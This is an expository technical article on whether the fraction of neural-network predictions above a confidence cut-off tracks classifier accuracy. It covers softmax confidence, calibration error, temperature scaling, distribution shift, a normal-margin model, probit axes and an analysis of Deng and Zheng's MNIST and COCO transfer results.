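# Does the share of highly confident predictions track a neural network's accuracy?

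## How confident predictions and accuracy are counted

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a cell under a microscope. Its accuracy is the fraction of inputs it labels correctly. Measuring accuracy requires the correct labels, but often nobody knows them for the data on which the classifier will be used. With each label, the classifier also produces a number for how strongly it favours that label, and anyone can count how many of these numbers are close to 1 without knowing the correct labels. The question is whether this count can substitute for accuracy.

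The main reason to want a substitute for labelled test data is cost. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give the example of licence-plate readers, for which annotating test photographs is expensive and even labelling every car would miss much of the variety in light and weather on real roads. In medicine, experts may be unavailable. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a local hospital whose MRI scans follow a different protocol from the training scans, with no specialist available to annotate them. Language models can now label text, but Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, put the price of running a frontier model over several million texts at five to six figures, and someone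 would still have to check the labels.

Deng and Zheng included the most direct substitute for accuracy as a baseline for their own method. This baseline treats every prediction above a set confidence level as correct and the rest as wrong, then reports the fraction treated as correct.

### From raw scores to a confidence

Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph and produces a raw score, or logit, for each class: 4 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for fox. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

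$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. The network's label is the class with the largest probability, here "cat", and its confidence is that probability, 0.844.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Because of the exponential, confidence rises quickly as the leading score grows. A cat score of 8 instead of 4 would give a confidence of 0.997. With $K$ classes, confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, and in exact arithmetic it never quite reaches 1, so "completely confident" means above some cut-off, such as 0.99. The formula uses only the scores, so labelled data is needed to check whether a confidence of 0.844 means an 84 percent chance of being right.

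Some studies use other scores, such as entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Ibrahim and Zaki could not get usable probabilities from the interfaces of 19 language models, so they asked each model to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. A cut-off of 90 on this stated confidence may select different inputs from a cut-off of 0.9 on softmax probability.

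### Two counts on ten predictions

Write $y_i$ for the true label of input $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the label the network chooses and $c_i$ for its confidence. Let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Over $n$ inputs, accuracy $A$ and the confident share $S(t)$ at cut-off $t$ are

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c_i > t].$$

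The true label appears only in the formula for accuracy. Here are ten invented predictions, sorted by confidence:

| Image | True label | Label chosen | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.999 |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.998 |
| 3 | fox | dog | 0.995 |
| 4 | cat | cat | 0.993 |
| 5 | fox | fox | 0.97 |
| 6 | dog | dog | 0.94 |
| 7 | cat | cat | 0.91 |
| 8 | dog | dog | 0.82 |
| 9 | cat | fox | 0.66 |
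| 10 | fox | cat | 0.48 |

Seven of the ten labels are right, so $A = 0.7$. The confident share is 0.4 at a cut-off of 0.99, 0.5 at 0.95, 0.7 at 0.9 and 0.9 at 0.5, so it means very little without its cut-off. At 0.9 it happens to equal the accuracy because two differences cancel out. Image 3 is labelled wrongly with high confidence, and image 8 is labelled correctly but falls below the cut-off.

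The average of the ten confidences, 0.877, is a separate measure. Li and colleagues describe it as a common estimate of accuracy but warn that it tends to overestimate accuracy, as it does here, when the probabilities are unadjusted.

Researchers in selective prediction, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, call the share of highly confident predictions "coverage". In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), the classifier answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Researchers use these measures to see how many inputs a system can handle at a tolerable error rate. One vision transformer in the study reached 99 percent accuracy on the 47 percent of images it was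 most confident about in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The 47 percent is the network's coverage at a 1 percent error rate, not an estimate of its accuracy on all the images.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied an entropy cut-off to 10,000 test images. The cut-off accepted 8,482 images, of which the network had mislabelled 174. Overall accuracy was 92.92 percent, so the network had also labelled 984 of the 1,518 rejected images correctly. Coverage, the share of images accepted, was therefore about eight points lower than accuracy. Gogulapati chose the cut-off to certify an error rate of at most 5 percent among accepted images, so there is no particular reason for coverage to match accuracy.

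The share of highly confident predictions can also exceed accuracy, and by a much wider margin. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers and returns a confidence score with its choice. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave 78 percent of items a score of at least 0.9 but labelled only 38.3 percent of those items correctly.

### Two meanings of unanimity

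"Unanimous confidence" can describe one network that puts nearly all its probability on a single class. It can also describe several networks, or several runs of one network, that all choose the same class. The confident share measures the former. The latter needs its own count, the unanimous share, which for $m$ networks or runs is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(1)} = \hat{y}_i^{(2)} = \dots = \hat{y}_i^{(m)}\right].$$

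Agreement between networks does not imply high confidence, or vice versa. If three networks each assign a probability of 0.4 to "cat" and 0.3 to each of the other two classes, they agree completely, but none is confident. If one network assigns 0.99 to "cat" and another assigns 0.99 to "dog", both are confident, but they disagree.

The unanimous share has no cut-off, but it depends on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives an example in which independent runs return one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. All $k$ runs then agree with probability $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, which is 73 percent for three runs and about 43 percent for eight, even though the system is unchanged. Frequent agreement also doesn't guarantee correct answers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, Jev gave twelve identical answers on 84 items and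 was right on 67 of them. Anthropic's Sonnet gave twelve identical answers on only 76 items but was right on 70 of them.

### Calibration, temperature scaling and shift

It is tempting to read a confidence of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance of being right. For a calibrated network that reading is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $|B_m|$:

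$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Splitting the ten predictions above at 0.9 gives two bins. The upper seven have a mean confidence of 0.972 and an accuracy of 0.857, a gap of 0.115. The lower three have a mean confidence of 0.653 and an accuracy of 0.333, a gap of 0.32. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.7 × 0.115 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.18. Studies commonly use 15 bins and thousands of predictions. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53 percent for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

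Because the formula takes an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. That 110-layer network was overconfident, but the newer networks tested on ImageNet in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tended to be underconfident.

Good calibration also does not make the confident share equal to accuracy. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, so its calibration is perfect. But its confident share is 100 percent at any cut-off below 0.95 and zero at any other, so it never equals the model's accuracy. Model B is right only 40 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, which is very poor, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 its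 confident share is 40 percent, the same as its accuracy. The two match because model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

Calibration and the ranking of errors also diverge in measured networks, though less sharply. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared the averaged probabilities of two networks with the better single network. The pair had a higher calibration error, 0.0339 against 0.0247, but ranked its errors lower in confidence. With predictions sorted from most to least confident, the first mistake came after 72.8 percent of them for the pair and after 18.3 percent for the single network.

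Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct miscalibration. It divides every raw score by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The value of $T$ is chosen using labelled examples held back from training. With $T = 2$, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.844 to 0.629. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead. In both cases the largest score remains the largest, so the label and the accuracy stay the same, but the confident share at a fixed cut-off can change. For Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

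All of this becomes harder when the data change. Source data resemble the data the network learned from, and target data are the new data on which we want to know its accuracy. A distribution shift is a difference between source and target data in the inputs, the labels or the relationship between inputs and labels. Deng and Zheng trained a digit classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran it on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Both sets use the digits 0 to 9, but the classifier's accuracy on SVHN was 25.46 percent.

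### Ordering, a straight line, equality

To find out whether the confident share tracks accuracy, researchers take cases for which they have labels and plot the confident share on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Three invented plots with the same axes show that "tracks" can mean quite different things.

Five points on a curve have confident shares of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 percent and accuracies of 50, 70, 80, 85 and 88 percent, respectively. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so a straight line would miss most of the points. But accuracy rises with every increase in the share, so the share ranks the cases correctly by accuracy and could be used to pick the most accurate one.

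Suppose the plot is a straight line, with shares of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent and accuracies of 55, 65, 75 and 85 percent. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of share. Anyone who knows the line's slope and intercept can calculate accuracy from the share, but finding those two numbers requires labelled cases. Reading the share itself as the accuracy would give an average error of 20 percentage points.

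On the diagonal, the share of highly confident predictions equals accuracy, so shares of 55, 65, 75 and 85 percent go with accuracies of 55, 65, 75 and 85 percent. Only in this case can the share replace accuracy directly. Equal values always fall on a rising straight line, and a rising straight line always gives the correct ordering, but the converses don't hold.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses Spearman's rank correlation to measure ordering and Pearson's correlation to measure linearity, together with $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. On the curve, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is about 0.82. On the straight line both equal 1, despite the 20-point error. The estimation error, which is the mean absolute gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, measures equality. Deng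 and colleagues also stretch both axes to spread out values near 0 and 100 percent, so a straight line on their axes is generally a curve on ordinary ones.

What each point in the plot represents also matters. Deng and colleagues distinguish dataset-centric tests, where each point is a dataset given to the same network, from model-centric tests, where each point is a network run on the same dataset. For the dataset-centric tests, they ran each network on datasets that included 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made by applying 19 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. For the model-centric tests, they collected 180 publicly available networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and compared them on one test set at a time.

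Dataset-centric and model-centric plots are different tests because networks differ in how readily they produce high confidence. Every point in a dataset-centric plot comes from the same network, with the same tendency towards high or low confidence from its training. That tendency can vary between points in a model-centric plot, where two networks with 80 percent accuracy might have confident shares of 60 and 90 percent. A line fitted to one network's results may therefore not fit a second network's, even on the same datasets.

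## Why the share and the accuracy can rise together

Any cut-off splits a network's predictions into those above it and those below it. Write $a_{\text{high}}$ for the accuracy of the predictions above the cut-off and $a_{\text{low}}$ for the accuracy of the rest. A fraction $S$ of the predictions lies above, so overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A = S\,a_{\text{high}} + (1-S)\,a_{\text{low}} = a_{\text{low}} + S\,(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}})$$

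This formula follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every network, cut-off and dataset. With the ten invented predictions and a cut-off of 0.9, six of the seven predictions above the cut-off and one of the three below it are right, so the accuracy is 0.333 + 0.7 × (0.857 − 0.333) = 0.7. The formula determines how accuracy will change with the share only if something keeps $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ constant.

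Suppose a network gets 99 percent of its confident predictions right and 55 percent of the others, on every dataset. Its accuracy $A$ on a dataset then depends only on the share $S$ of predictions that are confident, with $A = 0.55 + 0.44S$. A share of 0.6 gives an accuracy of 0.814, and a share of 0.8 gives 0.902. Accuracy rises linearly with the share, but the share is still a poor estimate of accuracy. It is 21 points too low at $S = 0.6$, and it equals the accuracy only at about 0.98.

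A second network might also get 99 percent of its confident predictions right, but 70 percent of the others. Its line is then $A = 0.70 + 0.29S$. At a share of 0.6 its accuracy is 0.874, six points above the first network's line, and at 0.8 it is 0.932, three points above. When the two networks are pooled, a higher share can even go with lower accuracy, since the second network at a share of 0.6 is more accurate than the first at 0.7 (0.874 against 0.858). Networks with different architectures may well differ in how often their less confident predictions are right.

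$a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ can also change within one network. If harder data cut the first network's share from 0.8 to 0.6 and also lower $a_{\text{low}}$ from 0.55 to 0.45, accuracy falls to 0.774, instead of the 0.814 it would be if $a_{\text{low}}$ stayed the same. A line through the two points then has a slope of 0.64, which is steeper than the difference between $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ at either the start (0.44) or the end (0.54). Even if the relationship is not a straight line, accuracy must rise with the share as long as $a_{\text{high}}$ exceeds $a_{\text{low}}$ and neither falls as the share grows.

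### Another source of a straight line

Fixed values of $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ are the simplest reason for a straight line, but a line can also appear while both move. The argument comes from quantification, the field that estimates how common a class is in unlabelled data. Its simplest method, Classify and Count, runs a classifier and counts the positive labels. Dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, write the expected count in terms of the classifier's true and false positive rates. Put "right" in place of the positive class and "confident" in place of a positive label, and their formula becomes

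$$S = rA + w(1-A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{S - w}{r - w}.$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of right answers that are confident, and $w$ is the fraction of wrong answers that are confident. If both stay fixed, accuracy is again a linear function of the share.

With $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.2$, the share is 0.62 when accuracy is 0.6 and 0.76 when accuracy is 0.8. Between these two cases, $a_{\text{high}}$ rises from 0.871 to 0.947 and $a_{\text{low}}$ from 0.158 to 0.333, but every case in between still lies exactly on the line, which has a slope of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

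When $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ are fixed, that slope is the difference between them, so it cannot exceed 1. When $r$ and $w$ are fixed and $r$ is larger, the slope is at least 1. So if a fitted line is clearly steeper than the diagonal, constant accuracies above and below the cut-off cannot explain it.

### When the share equals accuracy

Every right answer lies above or below the cut-off, so accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are right and above it plus the fraction that are right and below it. Every confident prediction is right or wrong, so the share is the fraction that are right and above plus the fraction that are wrong and above. Subtracting one from the other removes the confident right answers:

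$$A - S = P(\text{right and below the cut-off}) - P(\text{wrong and above it})$$

The share of highly confident predictions equals accuracy exactly when the number of right answers rejected for low confidence matches the number of wrong answers accepted. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, 984 of 10,000 predictions were rejected right answers and 174 were accepted wrong ones, so the share was 8.1 percentage points below accuracy.

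On the empathy task, Jev's confident errors made up about 48 percent of all items, and another 22 percent of items fell below the cut-off. By the identity, even if Jev had labelled all of that 22 percent correctly, the share of highly confident predictions would still have exceeded accuracy by 26 points.

Errors can cancel in the same way when a classifier is used to count the observations in each class. In an example from dos Reis and colleagues, a classifier sorts 1,500 observations, of which 1,000 are positive. It misses 170 positives and labels 170 negatives as positive, so its count of 1,000 is correct although its accuracy is 77 percent. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces the bias of plain counting to the difference between false positives and false negatives.

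This balance breaks when accuracy changes. With $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.2$, the share equals accuracy only when accuracy is two thirds. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the share falls from 0.76 to 0.41, going from four points too low to eleven points too high. Dos Reis and colleagues show that the error of uncorrected counting grows linearly as the class proportion moves away from the one value where the mistakes cancel. Their example is a classifier that tells females of two mosquito species apart by their flight. They also note that the threshold at which the mistakes cancel depends on the proportion being estimated. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), which finds the balancing threshold on labelled source data and keeps it for the target data.

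The two groups could also balance because both are empty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the network is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. A network with 70 percent accuracy could then accept 70 percent of its inputs without a mistake. If it accepted 90 percent, about 78 percent of those answers (0.7/0.9) would be right. With the cut-off exactly between the right and the wrong answers, $a_{\text{high}}$ is 1, $a_{\text{low}}$ is 0, and the share equals the accuracy. If one cut-off separated right from wrong on every dataset, the share would equal the accuracy on all of them.

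The identity does not depend on calibration. Galil and colleagues' model B was badly calibrated, but its share equaled its accuracy because both of its groups were empty.

### What perfect calibration guarantees

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a network as perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the fraction of its predictions that are correct equals that confidence. Its overall accuracy therefore equals its mean confidence. Suppose such a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.6 and 300 at 0.9. It gets 60 of the first group and 270 of the second right, so its accuracy is 330/400, or 0.825, which is also its mean confidence.

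Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves a two-class version. The proof calibrates the scores separately for inputs predicted positive and inputs predicted negative, then adds up the probabilities that the predictions are right. The scores must be calibrated on the target data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, note that modern networks often don't meet this condition, especially after a distribution shift.

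Garg and colleagues found that their network's mean confidence misestimated its accuracy by 18.1 points on natural variants of ImageNet and by 33.5 points on a collection of satellite images. Temperature scaling on source data reduced these errors to 6.0 and 12.8 points. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses mean calibrated scores to monitor safety classifiers, describes the same limit. The mean is an unbiased estimate of how often the classifier's verdicts are correct as long as the scores are calibrated on current traffic, but drift can break that calibration before anyone refits them.

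Even perfect calibration on the target data does not fix the slope between the share and accuracy. It makes $a_{\text{high}}$ equal to the mean confidence above the cut-off and $a_{\text{low}}$ equal to the mean confidence below it, and both means can change from one dataset to the next. Here are three invented datasets on which a network is perfectly calibrated, with a cut-off of 0.9:

| Dataset | Predictions above the cut-off | Predictions below it | Confident share | Accuracy |
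|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% at 0.99 | 40% at 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 60% at 0.95 | 40% at 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 50% at 0.99 | 50% at 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.920 |

Datasets 1 and 2 have the same share but differ in accuracy by almost eight points. Dataset 3 has the smallest share and the highest accuracy, so perfect calibration also does not guarantee that a larger share means higher accuracy.

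If a network is calibrated, its share of confident predictions limits what its accuracy can be. With ten classes and a cut-off of 0.9, confidences lie between 0.1 and 0.9 below the cut-off and between 0.9 and 1 above it, so a share of 0.6 is compatible with any accuracy from about 58 to 96 percent. At a cut-off of 0.99, at most one in a hundred of a calibrated network's confident predictions is wrong, and at least a tenth of its other predictions are right. The share must therefore be lower than the accuracy whenever the share is below about 0.9.

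### A model with normally distributed margins

The share and accuracy often rise together, plausibly because both depend on how hard the inputs are. Harder inputs lie closer to the boundary between classes, where a network makes more mistakes and assigns lower confidence to its predictions. The following two-class model illustrates this idea but does not describe any real network.

The model uses the signed margin that Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) define in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. The margin is the confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, their confidence score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen label, so it is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and has no upper limit. They observe that margin distributions often resemble a normal distribution, sometimes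 a skewed one. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, used a related model with two normal distributions of equal spread to study counting without correction.

Let the margin be normally distributed with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1. A prediction is right when its margin is positive and confident when the size of the margin exceeds 1, which corresponds to $p > 0.88$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, then

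$$A = \Phi(m), \qquad S = \Phi(m-1) + \Phi(-m-1).$$

The last term is the fraction of confident errors. Easier datasets have a larger $m$, and nothing else changes:

| $m$ | Accuracy | Confident share | $a_{\text{high}}$ | $a_{\text{low}}$ | Confident errors | $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.159 | −0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.375 | 0.822 | 0.613 | 0.067 | −0.318 |
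| 1 | 0.841 | 0.523 | 0.956 | 0.715 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.698 | 0.991 | 0.800 | 0.006 | 0.518 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.843 | 0.998 | 0.864 | 0.001 | 1.006 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.942 | <0.001 | 2.001 |

The share ranks all six rows correctly by accuracy, but the relation is sharply curved when both are plotted as percentages. Accuracy rises 34 points from $m = 0$ to $m = 1$ and only 14 from $m = 1$ to $m = 2$, while the share rises 21 points and then 32. Both $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ rise with each row of the table, whereas a straight line of the first kind would require them to stay fixed.

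Only the row with $m = 1$ is perfectly calibrated. Among predictions whose margin has size $x$, there are $e^{2mx}$ right ones for each wrong one, while the network's probabilities imply $e^{2x}$. The network is therefore overconfident on harder data ($m < 1$) and underconfident on easier data ($m > 1$), but the share still rises with accuracy across the rows. Even in the calibrated row, the share is 32 points below accuracy.

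The ordering fails when accuracy drops below 50 percent. The formula for $S$ gives the same value for $m$ and $-m$, so a share of 0.523 can go with an accuracy of 84 percent or 16 percent. A network's accuracy can fall below 50 percent on part of its data. Jones and colleagues trained a network to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs, and found that it was wrong more often than right on one group of images. Raising the cut-off lowered the accuracy of the remaining predictions on that group. They also prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal, a higher cut-off raises accuracy among the confident predictions if overall accuracy is at least 50 percent and lowers it otherwise.

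The share also depends on the standard deviation of the margins. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the network in the $m = 1$ row doubles every margin, so the mean and the standard deviation both become 2. Accuracy stays at 0.841, but the share rises from 0.523 to 0.758.

### Probit axes

Some of the bending comes from the scale. Accuracy and the share both lie between 0 and 1, and a quantity with such limits can follow a linear trend only over a bounded range, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plot accuracies on probit axes instead. The probit of a fraction $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point below which that fraction of a standard normal distribution lies. The probits of 50, 84.1, 97.7 and 99.9 percent are 0, 1, 2 and about 3, so the step from 97.7 to 99.9 percent takes up about as much room on these axes as the step from 50 to 84.1 percent.

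In the margin model the probit of accuracy is exactly $m$. Once confident errors are rare, $S$ is almost equal to $\Phi(m-1)$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(A) \approx \Phi^{-1}(S) + 1.$$

This is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the constant is the cut-off. The last column of the table shows how good the approximation is. The probit of the share rises by 0.95 between $m = 1$ and $m = 2$ and by 0.995 between $m = 2$ and $m = 3$. Between $m = 0$ and $m = 1$ it rises by only 0.53, because at $m = 0$ confident errors make up half the share. If the standard deviation is 2 on every dataset, the constant becomes 0.5, so two networks with different spreads have different lines on probit axes too.

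The idea has a precedent in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which assigns each network a skill and each image a normally distributed difficulty. Under this model, accuracies on two test sets fall on a straight line when plotted on probit axes. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a straight line for CIFAR-10 has an $R^2$ of 0.996 on probit axes, compared with 0.981 on ordinary axes. Such tests compare one accuracy with another, so they support the choice of axes but are not evidence about the confident share.

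Probit axes do not make every relation linear. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports fits on four new test sets. Switching to probit axes raised $R^2$ from 0.91 to 0.94 on one and from 0.89 to 0.94 on another, but barely changed it on the other two. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found relations that stay curved on probit axes when the data contain spurious correlations, where a feature tends to accompany a label without determining it.

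### Sampling error and narrow ranges

The points on such a plot are measurements with sampling error. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) proves that accuracy measured on $n$ random inputs is an unbiased estimate with variance proportional to $1/n$. The same argument applies to the share $S$, whose standard error is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$. For a share of 0.8, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7.8 percentage points with 100 inputs, 2.5 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 10,000.

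The slope of the line multiplies this error. With a slope of 0.44, an error of 2.5 points in the share becomes 1.1 points in the estimated accuracy, and with a slope of 1.43 it becomes 3.5. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to collect, but measuring accuracy requires labels, so the accuracies tend to be noisier than the shares. Miller and colleagues draw a 95 percent interval around each accuracy they plot.

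More data will not remove a gap that comes from an imbalance between the two groups. In Gogulapati's test, the 8.1-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.65 points, so chance cannot explain it.

Noise can also hide a curve when the accuracies cover a narrow range. Between accuracies of 84 and 93 percent, the margin model's curve stays within 0.7 points of the straight line joining its ends. With 1,000 labelled images per dataset, each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, which is too large for the bend to show. Between 50 and 98 percent, the curve departs from the line joining its ends by up to 16 points.

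In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) study this effect for accuracies on two datasets. They assume that the datasets are not too different and that a more accurate network correctly classifies nearly every example that a less accurate one does. From this they bound how far any network can be from a common line, and part of the bound is proportional to the range of accuracies. With their values for ImageNet and a newer version of its test set, that part is 8.4 points for networks spread over 62 points of accuracy and 1.3 points for networks spread over 10.

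A high $R^2$ does not rule out a curve either. For 66 ImageNet networks, Mania and Sra report an $R^2$ of 0.988 for a straight line on ordinary axes, but that line misses one network by 4.4 points. A probit line reaches 0.998 with a largest miss of one point, and a line with a single kink reaches 0.997.

A line fitted to one set of cases can be wrong beyond them. In the margin model, the line that fits well for accuracies between 84 and 93 percent gives an accuracy of 73 percent at a share of 0.317, where the true accuracy is 50 percent.

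## One fixed cut-off tried on several datasets

The arithmetic doesn't determine how closely the confident share follows accuracy in practice, so this has to be measured. Deng and Zheng ran an early direct test. As a baseline, they estimated accuracy as the share of predictions with confidence above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The idea came from pseudo-labelling, which trains a network using its own confident predictions as labels, on the assumption that they are probably right.

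They tested two classifiers. The first was LeNet-5, a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which they tested on the house numbers of SVHN and on USPS, another set of digits. The second was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that they adapted to 12 classes, such as dog, bus and bottle, using photographs from COCO. They tested it on images of the same classes from Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet. ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, so that collection was not entirely new to it. All figures in the table are percentages.

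| Classifier | Test set | Accuracy | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SVHN | 25.46 | 10.09 | 7.97 | 7.03 |
| Digits | USPS | 64.08 | 43.60 | 37.22 | 32.94 |
| Natural images | Pascal | 86.13 | 88.34 | 84.32 | 78.61 |
| Natural images | ImageNet | 88.83 | 90.17 | 86.50 | 81.33 |
| Natural images | Caltech | 93.40 | 93.28 | 90.78 | 87.71 |

The share of highly confident predictions ranks the test sets correctly by accuracy at every cut-off. It also ranks all five correctly together, although they come from two different networks. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking would put three datasets in the right order one time in six, and two datasets half the time.

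Deng and Zheng did not fit lines to these shares, but their figures are enough to do so. At a cut-off of 0.9, the least-squares line through the three natural-image points has a slope of about 0.78 and is within 0.4 percentage points of each. The line through the two digit points has a slope of about 1.49. Neither fit establishes a linear relation, because any two points lie on a line, and three points that span only seven percentage points of accuracy would look nearly straight on many curves.

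The two lines also differ from each other. The natural-image line predicts about 51 percent accuracy on USPS, 13 or 14 points too low, and the digit line predicts 132 percent on Pascal. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the natural-image slope from 1.47 to 0.78 but raises the digit slope from 1.15 to 1.49.

Neither of the two simple explanations for a straight line fits the digit points. The slope of 1.49 is too steep for fixed accuracies above and below the cut-off. Fixed values of $r$ and $w$, the fractions of right and wrong answers that are confident, could produce this slope, but accuracy would then have to be zero or less at a share of zero. The digit line gives an accuracy of 15 percent there, which would require an impossible negative $w$. So $r$, $w$ or both must have differed between SVHN and USPS.

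The share of predictions with confidence above 0.9 underestimates accuracy by 5.7 to 7.5 points on the natural images, 18.4 points on SVHN and 31.1 points on USPS. This share includes wrong predictions as well as right ones, so the network must have labelled at least 31 percent of all USPS images correctly with a confidence of 0.9 or less. That is nearly half of its correct predictions on USPS. On SVHN, the same calculation gives at least 72 percent of correct predictions.

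### No cut-off suited both tasks

On the natural images, the estimation error is 1.2 points at a cut-off of 0.7, 2.3 at 0.8 and 6.9 at 0.9. On the digits, the error is 17.9, 22.2 and 24.8 points. The best cut-off for natural images is therefore close to 0.7, but at 0.7 the share is still far too low on both digit sets. Lowering the cut-off further would raise the digit shares, but also the natural-image shares, two of which (out of three) are already too high at 0.7.

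A fixed correction does not solve the problem either. Adding 6.9 points to each natural-image share at 0.9 would bring all three estimates within about 1.2 points of the true accuracy, but it would leave the USPS estimate 24 points too low. Deng and Zheng point out that nobody can pick the best cut-off in practice, because the test labels are missing and the test data keep changing.

They instead used regression on features of the whole dataset. They made thousands of artificial datasets from labelled images by replacing the backgrounds and applying three random transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The images kept their labels, so the classifier's accuracy on each artificial dataset was known. They could then fit a regression to estimate how accuracy depends on the difference between a dataset and the training data.

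Their simplest measure of the difference between two datasets was the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the network's internal features on each. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91 across the artificial datasets. A second regression used a small neural network that took the means and a summary of the covariances as inputs, along with the distance.

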